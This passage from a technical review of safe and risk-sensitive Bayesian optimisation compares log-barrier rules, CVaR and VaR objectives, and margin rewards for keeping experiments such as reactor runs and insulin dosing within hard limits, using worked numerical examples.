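Pourmohamad and Lee acknowledge that their method sometimes crosses the boundary, because the model learns where the boundary is partly by going just beyond it. On two synthetic problems, 21% and 12% of the points it chose were infeasible, and on a simulated groundwater clean-up with six pumping rates to set, 86% were. A standard method for constrained Bayesian optimisation did worse on all three, at 51%, 82% and 95%. They suggest that the lower rate could be useful where infeasible trials risk damaging equipment. But a method that crosses the limit in 12% of its trials would probably wreck the reactor within the first ten or so. The method suits computer models, where an infeasible trial wastes only computing time.

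### A barrier on the lower confidence bound

Krishnamoorthy and Doyle (2022), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization using Interior-Point Methods*, put the lower confidence bound inside the logarithm. Their rule, again written for maximisation, picks the setting with the highest value of

α(x) + η Σᵢ log[μᵢ(x) − βσᵢ(x)],

where α is any scoring rule for performance that ignores the limits. The logarithm is undefined unless the lower bound is positive, so the optimiser can only choose settings that the model considers safe with confidence. In the reactor example with β = 2, the first setting has a lower bound of 2 K and remains available. The second has a lower bound of −5 K, and no gain in yield can make the optimiser choose it.

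Krishnamoorthy and Doyle prove that, for each limit, every trial is safe with at least a chosen probability, provided the confidence bounds hold and the optimiser starts from a known safe setting. The optimiser may still miss the best setting overall. If the safe region has two separate parts, it may be unable to reach the second without testing unsafe settings between them.

The rule produces a margin with two components. If the model's uncertainty is roughly constant near the optimum and α is the predicted performance, the final margin is

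βσ + η/λ.

The first component covers the model's uncertainty and shrinks as runs accumulate. The second is the ordinary barrier margin, which remains if η stays fixed. In the test problem with β = 2, σ = 0.01 and η = 0.06, the total margin is 0.08 and falls towards 0.06 as the model improves.

Krishnamoorthy and Doyle treat η as a small number that the user may hold constant or reduce, and they use 0.001 in a worked example. In the test problem, that value would eventually leave a margin of 0.001, and 48% of runs would cross the limit because of scatter in the realised setting. The lower confidence bound does not account for that scatter, so an experimenter who wants protection from it has to choose η with the scatter in mind.

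### The insulin study

Krishnamoorthy and Doyle tested the method on mealtime insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which causes complications over years, and too much can push it below 70 mg/dl, which can be fatal. The hard limit is therefore 70 mg/dl, and the margin is the lowest glucose reading after the post-meal peak, minus 70.

The experiment used ten virtual adults from a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for pre-clinical trials. Each ate up to 15 identical meals, each containing 80 g of carbohydrate. The first dose was 0.5 units, which was safe for all ten, and the algorithm could then choose any dose up to 20 units. After each meal it received six hours of noisy glucose readings. It found the optimum dose within five meals for every patient. Some sensor readings fell below 70 mg/dl because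 of noise, but the simulated blood glucose never did.

The mean-based barrier crossed the limit on the second trial, causing severe hypoglycaemia, but later found the optimum. A third method, which multiplies the performance score by the predicted probability of staying within the limit, tried doses that would have killed a real patient. A SafeOpt-type method, which also uses confidence bounds but has no barrier, never crossed the limit and performed about as well as the new method. This suggests that the confidence bound prevented violations in these tests and that the logarithm was mainly a convenient way to enforce the bound.

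The patients were simulated, and Krishnamoorthy and Doyle fixed the model's parameters in advance instead of refitting them after each meal. Fixing the parameters can change how the methods compare. In a simpler example in the same paper, the SafeOpt-type method stayed safe with fixed parameters but didn't reach the optimum until they were refitted. The identical meals also made the task easier, because the best dose never changed.

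### Barrier algorithms from 2025 and 2026

*Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar rule for tuning controllers. The rule scores performance with a confidence bound that favours uncertain settings and puts a log barrier on a pessimistic estimate of each margin. Because the score has an exact gradient, the optimiser can search a continuous range of settings, whereas most SafeOpt-type methods need a grid, which becomes impractical with more than a few settings. As with Krishnamoorthy and Doyle's method, the user does not have to supply a bound on the slopes.

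They also bound the score lost to the barrier by mη, the same bound as for concave problems with m limits. But the score from a Gaussian process is rarely concave, and the proof assumes that a point where the gradient is zero is also the global optimum of a related function, which need not be true for such a score. The bound is therefore best treated as a guide to the loss, not a guarantee. The printed formulas add the uncertainty to the predicted margin, which makes the estimate optimistic, although the text calls it pessimistic, so anyone implementing the method should check the sign.

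In simulations of swinging up a pendulum on a cart, every setting the algorithm suggested was feasible, compared with 89% for an evolutionary search and 55% for random search. In a driving simulator, where one car had to follow another at a safe distance, 90% of its settings were feasible, compared with 67% and 12%. The failures included runs where the controller could not find a valid command and a few where the car changed lanes in a bend. Wang and colleagues did not test any other safe Bayesian method, so the results do not show whether the barrier improves on SafeOpt. A 10% failure rate would also be far too high if crossing the limit were irreversible.

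*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the gradient-based approach to training a language model to be more helpful while keeping measures of harmlessness above set thresholds. "Zeroth-order" means that the algorithm estimates slopes from measured values alone, as LB-SGD does when it has only sensor readings. Here, human judgements replace the sensor readings, and each "setting" is a version of the model.

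Their algorithm uses the lower confidence bound of the margin in the denominator of the barrier gradient. LB-SGD uses the average reading there and applies the lower bound only to the step length. With the lower bound in the denominator, an error in the margin tends to strengthen the push away from the limit. As long as the estimates stay within their error bounds, the true margin never falls below cη at the algorithm's steps, and it stays above cη/2 at the nearby settings tested to measure slopes. This floor is again low. It would be at most 0.005 in the test problem, and c shrinks rapidly as the number of limits grows.

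The analysis also shows that the algorithm needs margins accurate to the order of η² but slopes accurate only to the order of η, because a margin error is divided by the square of a small margin. An experimenter with a limited number of runs therefore has reason to repeat some at the current setting as well as try new directions around it.

In a small synthetic task with three limits, the barrier method never crossed a limit in 2,000 steps with any of ten random seeds. A rival method that corrects violations after they occur was outside the limits in about two-thirds of its steps, but reached a higher final reward. The pattern was the same with a 3-billion-parameter language model and simulated human judgements. The barrier method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 without a violation, while the rival method reached 2.94 but broke the limit in 43.5% of its steps.

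Chen and colleagues reduce noise by generating the two responses in each comparison from the same random seed, which cancels most of the randomness. This would not carry over to a laboratory, because a chemist cannot run two batches with the same thermostat error. Usmanova and colleagues assume fresh noise in every measurement, which is closer to laboratory conditions, but estimating slopes then takes more runs. The cautious denominator does not depend on shared seeds, and an experimenter could use it with ordinary sensor readings.

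## Risk-sensitive and CVaR objectives

Risk-sensitive objectives score a setting by the distribution of its outcomes and give the bad ones extra weight. If noise sometimes carries a run over a hard limit, and the crossing lowers the recorded outcome, settings close to the limit score badly and the optimiser avoids them. The resulting margin depends on how much the experiment varies from run to run, unlike the margin that a log barrier produces.

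### Scoring an outcome that varies

Let Y be the outcome of a run at a given setting, with higher values better. The mean-variance objective is

E[Y] − a Var[Y],

where the weight a says how much average performance the experimenter would give up for less scatter. Variance counts surprisingly good runs against a setting as well as bad ones.

Exponential utility gives the score

−(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θY)], with θ > 0.

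For normally distributed outcomes R, the risk-sensitive objective −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θR)], with θ > 0, equals the mean minus θ/2 times the variance. A rare large loss can lower the objective much further than this formula predicts, because the weight on an outcome grows exponentially as the outcome gets worse.

Value-at-risk (VaR) is a quantile. For a tail fraction q it is

v_q(Y) = inf{y : P(Y ≤ y) ≥ q},

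so with q = 5%, one run in twenty does that badly or worse. CVaR is the average outcome over the worst fraction q, which equals the average of the VaR over all smaller tail fractions:

c_q(Y) = (1/q) ∫₀^q v_u(Y) du.

CVaR is the average over the worst fraction q of outcomes, so it equals the ordinary mean at q = 1 and approaches the worst case as q shrinks. Papers that minimise losses reverse the signs and often quote 1 − q, so "CVaR at 0.95" can mean the average over the worst 5%.

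Rockafellar and Uryasev found an expression for CVaR that does not require the quantile in advance. Go, Qian and Yoon (2026), in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, write it for losses. For outcomes where higher is better it becomes

c_q(Y) = max over t of { t − (1/q) E[max(t − Y, 0)] }.

A small increase in t raises the first term by the same amount and subtracts P(Y < t)/q times that amount through the second. The expression therefore stops rising when a fraction q of outcomes lies below t, so the best t is the VaR. An optimiser can search over t and the settings together.

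Suppose two recipes for the 200 °C reactor give these yields in ten runs each, in percent and sorted from worst to best:

- Hot recipe: 0, 76, 78, 79, 80, 80, 81, 82, 82, 82
- Cool recipe: 69, 70, 70, 70, 71, 71, 71, 72, 72, 72

The zero comes from a run that overheated and that the interlock aborted. The worst 20% of ten runs is the worst two, so the hot recipe's CVaR is (0 + 76)/2 = 38. The maximum of Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression over t is also 38, which it reaches at t = 76 (76 − 5 × 7.6 = 38). At t = 70, it gives 35.

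| Score | Hot recipe | Cool recipe | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 72.0 | 70.8 | Hot |
| Mean minus 0.01 × variance | 66.2 | 70.8 | Cool |
| Exponential utility, θ = 0.1 | 23.0 | 70.8 | Cool |
| VaR, worst 20% | 76 | 70 | Hot |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 38 | 69.5 | Cool |

The hot recipe scores better on VaR because VaR does not depend on how bad the outcomes below the quantile are. The VaR would still be 76 however much damage the aborted run had caused.

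### The loss has to be in the data

These measures depend only on the outcome that the experimenter records. If the chemist deletes the aborted run as a technical failure, the hot recipe's CVaR over the worst 20% rises from 38 to 77, and the hot recipe beats the cool one on every score in the table. A batch might also peak at 203 °C and give an excellent yield while weakening the vessel. The recorded yield then improves as the optimiser crosses the limit, and CVaR of yield does not penalise the crossing.

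CVaR computed from past runs also leaves out any kind of loss that hasn't happened yet. In the test problem, 2.3% of runs at a margin of 0.04 cross the limit, but there is an even chance that 30 runs in a row won't. If none do, the CVaR computed from those 30 results includes no loss from crossing, and the optimiser moves closer to the limit.

The experimenter can set a penalty in advance for crossing a limit and apply it whenever a sensor shows that the limit was passed, whether or not anything broke. *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Margraf, Hanselle and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark based on an exothermic batch reactor. The cost of each run is its operating cost, plus a heavy penalty if the temperature exceeds a set threshold. The recipes with the lowest operating cost are also the most likely to exceed that threshold, so minimising the average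 cost can be unsafe.

### The test problem with a crossing cost of 10

In the test problem, let a run at intended setting x earn x, and lose 10 if the realised setting crosses the limit at 1. The cost is ten times the most the experiment could earn at the limit. With margin h = 1 − x and noise σ = 0.02, the crossing probability is p = Φ(−h/0.02), and the expected outcome is

1 − h − 10 Φ(−h/0.02).

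Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives

(10/0.02) φ(h/0.02) = 1, so φ(h/0.02) = 0.002,

where φ is the standard normal density. Solving for h gives h/0.02 = √(−2 ln(0.002√(2π))) = 3.25, a margin of 0.065. The plain average therefore does create a margin once crossing has a price.

For CVaR over the worst 5%, suppose crossings happen in fewer than 5% of runs. All of them then fall in the worst 5%, where they make up a share p/0.05 = 20p. The average over that tail is

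1 − h − 10 × 20p = 1 − h − 200 Φ(−h/0.02).

CVaR multiplies the penalty for crossing the limit by 20, so the condition becomes φ(h/0.02) = 0.0001. This gives h/0.02 = 4.07 and a margin of 0.081. If performance depended on the actual setting instead of the intended one, the margin would change by less than 0.0001.

| Objective | Effective crossing cost | Margin | Crossing probability per run | Chance of 100 runs without a crossing |
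|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10 | 0.065 | 0.057% | 94.5% |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 50 | 0.074 | 0.010% | 99.0% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 200 | 0.081 | 0.0023% | 99.8% |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1,000 | 0.089 | 0.0004% | 99.96% |

The other risk measures also have the same effect here as increasing the loss per crossing. The variance is 100p(1 − p), or nearly 100p when crossings are rare, so a mean-variance objective with a = 1 has an effective loss of about 110 per crossing and a margin of 0.078. Exponential utility with θ = 0.5 has an effective loss of about 295 and a margin of 0.083. In this problem, CVaR has no benefit for an experimenter who knows the loss from a crossing and cares about the long-run average. It is useful when the loss is uncertain or when one crossing would end the campaign.

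For a general crossing cost C, shadow price λ and tail fraction q, the same derivation gives

h = σ √(2 ln[C/(qλσ√(2π))]),

with q = 1 for the expected value. The log barrier's margin, η/λ, halves when performance rises twice as fast. Here λ sits inside a logarithm and a square root, so doubling it only reduces the CVaR margin from 0.081 to 0.078. Doubling the noise raises that margin to 0.156, whereas the barrier's margin would not change. For an irreversible limit both differences favour the risk-sensitive objective. The formula is also forgiving about C, since an experimenter who overstates the cost tenfold adds only about 0.011 to the CVaR margin.

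The formula holds only when crossings are rarer than the tail fraction. Below a margin of 0.033, more than 5% of runs cross, so the worst 5% are all crossings and CVaR equals x − 10, which rises with x. A local optimiser starting there would move to x = 1.2, where every run crosses. Maximising the expected value from the same point would move it back, so a local search should start well inside the safe region or use the expected value first.

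### CVaR of the margin itself

CVaR can also apply to the constraint function, which removes the need for a recorded loss. In Go and colleagues' design method, each constraint depends on uncertain parameters, and its CVaR must stay on the safe side of zero.

In the test problem, the realised margin is h − ε, and its average over the worst 5% of runs is h − 0.041. Requiring that average to be at least zero gives a margin of 0.041, which tightens the constraint by an amount that depends on the noise. With this margin, 2.0% of runs still cross the limit, and the chance of 100 runs without a crossing is 14%. An irreversible limit therefore needs a much smaller tail fraction than 5%.

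CVaR of the margin has the practical advantage that safe runs help to estimate it. With a limit of 200 °C, a batch that peaks at 192 °C still helps show how much the peak temperature varies. But averaging the margin treats a 10 K overshoot as ten times as bad as a 1 K overshoot. If the reaction runs away as soon as it passes 200 °C, the two are equally bad, and a fixed penalty for crossing the limit describes the damage better.

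### Finding the setting with the best CVaR

Measuring the CVaR of a setting directly takes many evaluations. *Bayesian Optimization of Risk Measures* (Cakmak, Astudillo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system where each evaluation takes an hour and an accurate estimate needs 100 of them, so scoring one setting would take more than four days.

They avoid this by modelling the individual outcomes. A Gaussian process predicts the outcome from the settings x and environmental variables w, such as feed impurity, which nobody controls in use but a simulator can set to any value. To score a setting, the algorithm draws many outcome curves over w from the model, averages the worst values on each curve, and then averages those results across the curves. Their printed formula sums one outcome too many when the tail contains a whole number of outcomes, so anyone implementing it should check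 the count.

The algorithm then picks the pair (x, w) whose result would, on average, most improve the best score available after the evaluation. Choosing w helps because evaluations at most values of w give little information about the tail. For example, if the outcome gets steadily worse as impurity rises, a single impurity level determines the VaR.

Cakmak and colleagues tested the method on two synthetic functions, a trading strategy, and the allocation of 10,000 daily COVID-19 tests among three populations of 50,000 to 100,000 people. The method matched or beat every benchmark with fewer than half as many evaluations. The benchmarks had to evaluate each setting at around ten values of w before they could score it. Much of the gain came from the model, since a version that used the same model but picked x and w at random was competitive with every benchmark.

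Nguyen, Dai and colleagues (2021) introduced CV-UCB, a simpler rule with a performance guarantee, in *Optimizing Conditional Value-At-Risk of Black-Box Functions*. The model gives upper and lower confidence bounds on the outcome at every (x, w). Taking the CVaR of each bound over w gives upper and lower bounds on a setting's true CVaR. CV-UCB selects the setting with the highest upper bound on CVaR. To choose w, it finds the tail fraction, up to q, at which the VaR's confidence interval is widest, and evaluates a w at which the outcome's confidence interval contains that whole interval. The paper proves that the average shortfall from the best possible CVaR goes to zero as evaluations accumulate, provided the model is right.

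Nguyen and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, with tail fractions of 10% to 30%. CV-UCB did about as well as the faster version of Cakmak and colleagues' method on one two-variable function and better on another. A second algorithm, which picks settings by sampling from the model, did worst with one evaluation at a time and best with three in parallel. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend CV-UCB for single evaluations and the sampling method for batches.

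### Noise that varies with the settings

An experimenter often can't identify the disturbances, let alone set them, and sees only that repeated runs disagree. Makarova, Usmanova and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization*, address this case with an algorithm called RAHBO, which optimises the mean-variance objective when the noise level differs between settings. It runs each chosen setting several times and computes the average and the variance of the results. One Gaussian process models the average and another models the variance. The next setting is the one with the highest value of

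(upper bound on the mean) − a × (lower bound on the variance).

For its final recommendation RAHBO reverses both bounds, so it reports the tested setting whose pessimistic score is highest.

Makarova and colleagues compared RAHBO with GP-UCB, a standard algorithm that optimises the mean. On a sine curve with two equal peaks, one much noisier than the other, they started from 10 settings and ran 60 rounds of ten measurements, with 30 repetitions. On Branin, a test function with three equal peaks, they ran 150 rounds of ten measurements, with 25 repetitions. GP-UCB measured the noisiest Branin peak most often, while RAHBO measured mostly the quieter ones.

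Makarova and colleagues also tuned four parameters of the Swiss free-electron laser, an X-ray source. In place of the machine, they used a neural network trained on real measurements. After 30 initial points, 200 rounds and 15 repetitions, RAHBO's recommended settings had much lower variance than GP-UCB's and only slightly lower pulse energy. This advantage disappeared when they reported the setting with the best single measurement, because noisy settings are the most likely to produce an exceptional result. In a fourth test, on a fraud-detection model, both algorithms reached similar accuracy, but RAHBO's varied less across five validation periods.

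RAHBO is better suited to these experiments than to problems with a hard limit. A rare crossing is hard to detect in ten repeats. At a margin of 0.04 in the test problem, there is a 79% chance that none of the ten crosses, and the measured variance then excludes the loss from crossing. The theory also assumes noise whose kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are, is at most 3, but a fixed loss with a 2.3% chance of occurring has a kurtosis of about 42. The Branin test used 1,500 measurements after the initial points, whereas tuning real hardware usually allows tens of runs.

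*Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL* (2026) introduces ERAHBO, an algorithm that reduces the number of repeats by using the estimated uncertainty to decide how often to repeat each setting. It keeps the same kind of guarantee as RAHBO. ERAHBO tunes the training of reinforcement-learning systems, where each run takes a lot of computation. Fewer repeats make the method more practical in a laboratory, but they don't make it easier to detect a rare crossing of a physical limit.

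### Several objectives at once

A setting that meets its yield target in 90% of runs and its purity target in 90% of runs may meet both in only 80%, so separate VaRs for yield and purity would be too optimistic. *Robust Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization Under Input Noise* (Daulton, Cakmak and colleagues, 2022) uses multivariate value-at-risk instead. For a given setting and probability, such as 90%, this is the set of target combinations that the setting meets simultaneously with at least that probability, excluding any combination that another in the set improves on.

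The MARS algorithm reduces the objectives to a single number by drawing random weights wᵢ in each round and scoring a run by its smallest weighted objective, min wᵢyᵢ. If that minimum is at least v in 90% of runs, every objective i is at least v/wᵢ in those runs. MARS maximises the VaR of the minimum, and different weights lead to different trade-offs between the objectives.

Daulton and colleagues motivate their method with the freeze-drying of vaccines, where a higher shelf temperature speeds up drying but irreversibly damages the product above a collapse threshold. Their clearest results come from a disc-brake design problem with two objectives, four constraints and random errors of up to 5% of each continuous parameter's range. A design that was optimal without noise met its specification in only 58.2% of cases, because it sat near the edge of the feasible region. A robust design met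 it in 95.3%. The noise hardly changed the two objectives, and they attribute the poor yield to violated constraints.

This is direct evidence that a risk-sensitive objective can create margin, but it depends on counting a violated constraint as a failure. VaR also does not account for outcomes in the remaining 4.7% of cases, which is acceptable when failure means that brakes do not pass inspection, but not when it means that a reactor explodes.

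### Newer algorithms and models that miss the tail

The guarantees for CV-UCB and similar methods require confidence intervals that widen as the experiment goes on, which makes the search too cautious in practice. *Bayesian Optimization of Robustness Measures Using Randomized GP-UCB-based Algorithms under Input Uncertainty* (Inatsu, 2025) instead draws the width at random each round from a fixed distribution. With 1,000 combinations of settings and disturbances, the intervals typically extend about four standard deviations on either side of the mean, however long the experiment lasts. The method covers CVaR, VaR, the mean and the worst case, and has a version for disturbances that the experimenter cannot control even during the search.

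Margraf and colleagues address a more serious problem, which is that every method so far relies on a well-chosen kernel. If the kernel is too smooth across the disturbances, the model fits most of the data well but flattens a narrow region of failures. They call such a model "tail-blind". In their illustration, losses rise sharply in a thin band of disturbances, and the smooth model recommends almost the worst design available. Kernels are usually chosen by how well they fit the data overall, which can favour a tail-blind model because failures are such a small part of the data.

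The HE-CV-UCB algorithm keeps several candidate models. It picks the design that looks best under the most optimistic candidate, finds the candidate that is most pessimistic for that design, and evaluates the disturbance at which the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic bounds is widest. It drops a candidate when its accumulated prediction errors exceed what its confidence bounds allow. In a simple test with one correct model and two that were too smooth, it eliminated the two smooth models after a median of 4 and 13 rounds.

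The reactor benchmark had three settings (reaction rate, reactant concentration and cooling intensity) and three disturbances (extra heat from impurities, degraded cooling and an uncertain starting temperature). The candidate models came from smaller reactors with the same chemistry. Volume grows faster than surface area, so a large reactor is harder to cool, and the small-reactor models underestimated how often it would overheat. Over ten repetitions, Margraf and colleagues found that HE-CV-UCB ended with the best CVaR. A method that averaged the candidates according to their fit did about as well early on but later got worse. On a robot-pushing task with milder model errors, HE-CV-UCB only matched the best alternative.

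The proof assumes that one of the candidates is correct, but the reactor test did not ensure this. A chemist could avoid some of the difficulty by modelling the peak temperature, which usually varies smoothly, and then adding the penalty for exceeding the limit. A model of the loss has to learn the sudden jump at 200 °C from the few runs that exceeded that temperature.

### Noise in the experiment and uncertainty in the model

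Scatter between runs and uncertainty in the model both add to the risk of crossing a limit. Suppose the reactor model predicts a mean peak of 190 °C, runs scatter around the true mean with a standard deviation of 5 K, and the prediction has a standard deviation of 4 K. The next run's chance of crossing 200 °C is 2.3% if we count only the scatter and 5.9% if we count both.

Cakmak and colleagues stress that they compute risk only over the disturbances, holding the outcome function fixed. Most other risk-sensitive algorithms do the same, and many favour uncertain settings during the search because those might turn out to be good.

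| Method | Effect of run-to-run noise on the score | Effect of model uncertainty on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence bound on the margin | None | Lowers it |
| Cakmak and colleagues' method | Lowers it | Averaged out, and attracts evaluations that would be informative |
| CV-UCB | Lowers it | Raises it during the search |
| RAHBO | Lowers it | Raises it during the search, lowers it in the final choice |
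| HE-CV-UCB | Lowers it | Raises it during the search; disagreement between models lowers it in the final choice |
| Go and colleagues' CVaR constraints | None | Makes the constraints stricter |

The search can therefore be dangerous even when the final recommendation is cautious. CV-UCB may test a setting near the limit because the severity of its tail is still unknown. The method's guarantee concerns average regret, so any single run may cross the limit. When every run must be safe, the experimenter needs a separate check on each trial. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle's barrier rule accepts any performance score, so a CVaR score could account for the scatter while the lower confidence bound excludes uncertain settings.

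### Why rare crossings need many runs or a simulator

CVaR over the worst 5% uses only one run in twenty, and crossings of the limit may be far rarer than that. If each run has probability p of crossing, it takes about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In the test problem, this is about 5,300 runs at the margin of 0.065 obtained by optimising the expected value. At the CVaR margin of 0.081 it is about 130,000, too many for any laboratory to confirm the margin by waiting for failures.

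The calculation in the test problem needed no observed failures because it assumed Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation. An experimenter can estimate that standard deviation to within about 13% from 30 safe runs and extrapolate to the tail, but the result then depends on the assumed noise distribution. Distributionally robust objectives, which optimise against the worst of several plausible distributions, reduce that dependence.

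Another option is a simulator, where the user can set the disturbances to the values that cause trouble. CV-UCB and HE-CV-UCB both rely on this control. On a real reactor, it would mean running a hot recipe with impure feed and weak cooling, which could cause the accident the margin is meant to prevent. A simulator can run that case safely, but as Cakmak and colleagues point out, any bias in it carries over to the recommended settings. If the simulated reactor runs away at 205 °C and the real one at 200 °C, the optimiser will measure its margin from a limit that is 5 °C too high.

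## Rewards for margin itself

An experimenter can also put a value on margin directly and add it to the objective. The optimiser then maximises

f(x) + R(h(x)),

where R is a reward that rises with the margin h. Unlike CVaR of the outcome, this doesn't require a price for a crossing or any record of one. The log barrier is the special case R(h) = η log h. Other shapes of R behave quite differently, and the simplest one often leaves no margin at all.

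### A linear reward

The simplest choice is R(h) = wh, which pays w units of performance for each unit of margin. In the test problem the objective becomes

x + w(1 − x) = w + (1 − w)x,

a straight line. If w is below 1, the line rises with x and the optimiser goes to x = 1.2, or stops at x = 1 if the experimenter also enforces the limit as a constraint. If w is above 1, the line falls, and the optimiser retreats to x = 0, where the margin is 1 and performance is zero. At w = 1 every setting scores the same. No weight makes the optimiser prefer a margin of 0.06.

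When the weight on margin and the shadow price of the limit are both constant, the optimum has no margin if the weight is below the shadow price and as much margin as possible if it is above.

A linear reward works better when performance rises more slowly near the limit. Suppose the shadow price in the 200 °C reactor is 0.3 points per kelvin at the limit and rises by 0.01 for each kelvin of margin. A weight of 0.4 then gives a margin of 10 K, where the shadow price reaches 0.4, and a weight of 0.5 gives 20 K. But the margin is sensitive to changes in the shadow price. If a new catalyst adds 0.1 to the shadow price everywhere, the weight of 0.4 gives no margin. A log barrier that also gave 10 K before the change would still leave 8.3 K.

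If performance rises ever faster towards the limit, the optimiser again never chooses an intermediate margin. For the curve e^(−10(1 − x)) from the discussion of log barriers, with the limit enforced, any weight noticeably below 1 gives zero margin, and any weight above 1 gives the maximum margin of 1. Das and Dennis (1997) discuss the general problem in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. A weighted sum can reach every part of a trade-off curve only if the curve is convex, which here means that each further unit of margin reduces performance by at least as much as the last. Where each further unit reduces performance by less than the last, the optimum jumps from one end of that stretch to the other as the weight changes.

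### A reward capped at a target

The experimenter can stop paying for margin beyond a target m\*:

R(h) = w min(h, m\*).

With m\* = 0.06 in the test problem, settings below 0.94 earn the full reward, so raising x towards 0.94 improves performance without reducing the reward. Above 0.94, performance rises by 1 and the reward falls by w per unit of x. For any w above 1, the best setting is therefore exactly x = 0.94, and doubling the weight from 2 to 4 does not change it.

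The capped reward is therefore a tightened constraint in another form. It differs only by a constant from a penalty of w max(0, m\* − h), which optimisation theory calls an exact penalty. *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) shows that, for convex problems with several limits that meet a standard regularity condition, the penalised and constrained problems have the same solution once the weight exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier (shadow price) among the limits.

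A margin reward and a tightened constraint behave differently if the experimenter underestimates the shadow price. With w = 2, a performance slope above 2 takes the optimiser past both the target and the limit, to x = 1.2, whereas a tightened constraint would still hold. Setting the weight far above any plausible shadow price guards against this, and has no downside as long as the reward uses the margin of the intended setting.

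If the reward instead uses the margin that each run actually achieves, the weight matters again. The average reward then rises with h at the rate w times the probability that a run falls short of the target. At the optimum this rate equals the shadow price, so

P(run falls short of m\*) = λ/w.

In the test problem, half of the runs fall short with w = 2, which puts the setting at the target, with a margin of 0.06. With w = 10, a tenth fall short and the margin is 0.086. The noise level now affects the margin, as it does under CVaR, and the experimenter can choose w based on the fraction of shortfalls they would accept.

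### Concave rewards

A concave reward increases by less with each further unit of margin. The optimiser adds margin h until the slope of the reward falls to the shadow price, R′(h) = λ, so it keeps some margin without maximising it. The faster the slope falls, the less the margin moves when the shadow price changes.

The table compares five rewards in the test problem as the slope of performance varies. The linear reward has a weight of 1.5, and the capped reward has a weight of 3 and a target of 0.06. The square-root reward is 0.49√h, the logarithmic one is 0.06 log h, and the saturating one is 0.40(1 − e^(−h/0.02)). With these weights, the last three rewards each give a margin of 0.06 when the slope is 1.

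| Slope of performance | Linear | Capped | Square root | Logarithm | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.120 | 0.074 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 2 | −0.200 | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.046 |
| 4 | −0.200 | −0.200 | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.032 |

The saturating reward comes closest to a fixed margin without a sudden failure. However, its slope at the limit is finite, so the optimum crosses the limit once performance rises more than 20 times as fast as in the test problem. The square root and the logarithm have infinite slope at zero margin, which always keeps the optimum within the limit, but they are undefined beyond it.

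An experimenter who knows the scatter and can assign a loss to crossing the limit doesn't have to guess the shape of the margin reward. The expected-loss term from the previous section, −10Φ(−h/0.02), is already a saturating reward on the safe side of the limit.

*AETDICE* (2026) uses a concave reward in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a control policy from the rewards its actions earn. A simulated two-legged walker was trained to cover ground using little energy, and it collapsed when efficiency was pushed too far. Adding log(s − s₀) to the objective, where s is a safety score and s₀ is 80% of the highest achievable score, prevented the collapse and kept the walker efficient. Because s₀ is based on an achievable score rather than a physical limit, the result supports using a concave reward more than it supports any particular margin.

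### Several limits: the sum or the smallest

Most equipment has more than one hard limit, so the experimenter has to combine the margins into one reward. Adding them up, the obvious method, lets the optimiser offset a lack of margin at one limit with a surplus at another.

Suppose a setting y has no effect on performance but moves the experiment away from one limit and towards another:

h₁ = y and h₂ = 0.12 − y/2.

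Each margin has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The sum of the margins is 0.12 + y/2, so maximising it within the safe region gives y = 0.24, where h₂ is zero and the experiment sits on the second limit. Maximising the smaller margin instead gives y = 0.08, where both margins equal 0.08.

| Quantity maximised | Margin to limit 1 | Margin to limit 2 | Chance of crossing either limit per run |
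|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of margins | 0.240 | 0 | 50% |
| Sum of logarithms | 0.120 | 0.060 | 0.13% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.099 | 0.070 | 0.02% |
| Smallest margin | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.006% |

Reweighting the sum does not help. The optimiser goes to the second limit if the second margin has less than twice the weight of the first, and to the first limit if it has more than twice the weight.

*Aggregation functions for engineering design trade-offs* distinguishes compensating strategies, in which a strong score on one criterion can make up for a weak score on another, from non-compensating strategies, in which it cannot. *Compensation and Weights for Trade-offs in Engineering Design* treats the degree of compensation as a parameter separate from the importance weights, and argues that a designer must set both. In the power mean of two margins, ((h₁ˢ + h₂ˢ)/2)^(1/s), the parameter s controls the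 degree of compensation. The power mean is the ordinary average at s = 1 and the harmonic mean at s = −1, and it approaches the smaller margin as s falls towards minus infinity. As s approaches zero it becomes the geometric mean, which has the same optimum as the sum of logarithms, so a log barrier allows some compensation but never lets a margin reach zero.

Another advantage of the smallest margin over the log barrier is that entering the same limit twice does not change it. However, the margins need a common scale. Margins of 10 K and 2 bar cannot be compared until the experimenter divides each by a quantity in the same units, such as the standard deviation of its noise. The smallest margin also has a kink wherever two margins tie for smallest, which is often where the optimum lies, and gradient-based optimisers handle kinks badly.

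Smooth substitutes exist. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes soft versions of the maximum and minimum of several rewards. Applied to margins, the soft minimum is

Σ hᵢe^(−αhᵢ) / Σ e^(−αhᵢ),

where α sets how closely it follows the true minimum. The choice of α can undo the purpose. At α = 1, margins of 0.24 and 0 score 0.106 in the example above, while a margin of 0.08 on both scores only 0.08, so the optimiser still prefers to sit on the second limit. At α = 50 the first pair scores almost zero. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) takes another route. It scores how well a controller meets a list of timed requirements, and replaces the usual minimum and maximum with arithmetic and geometric means. Improving any requirement can then raise the score, but a trajectory that satisfies the whole list still always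 has a positive score.

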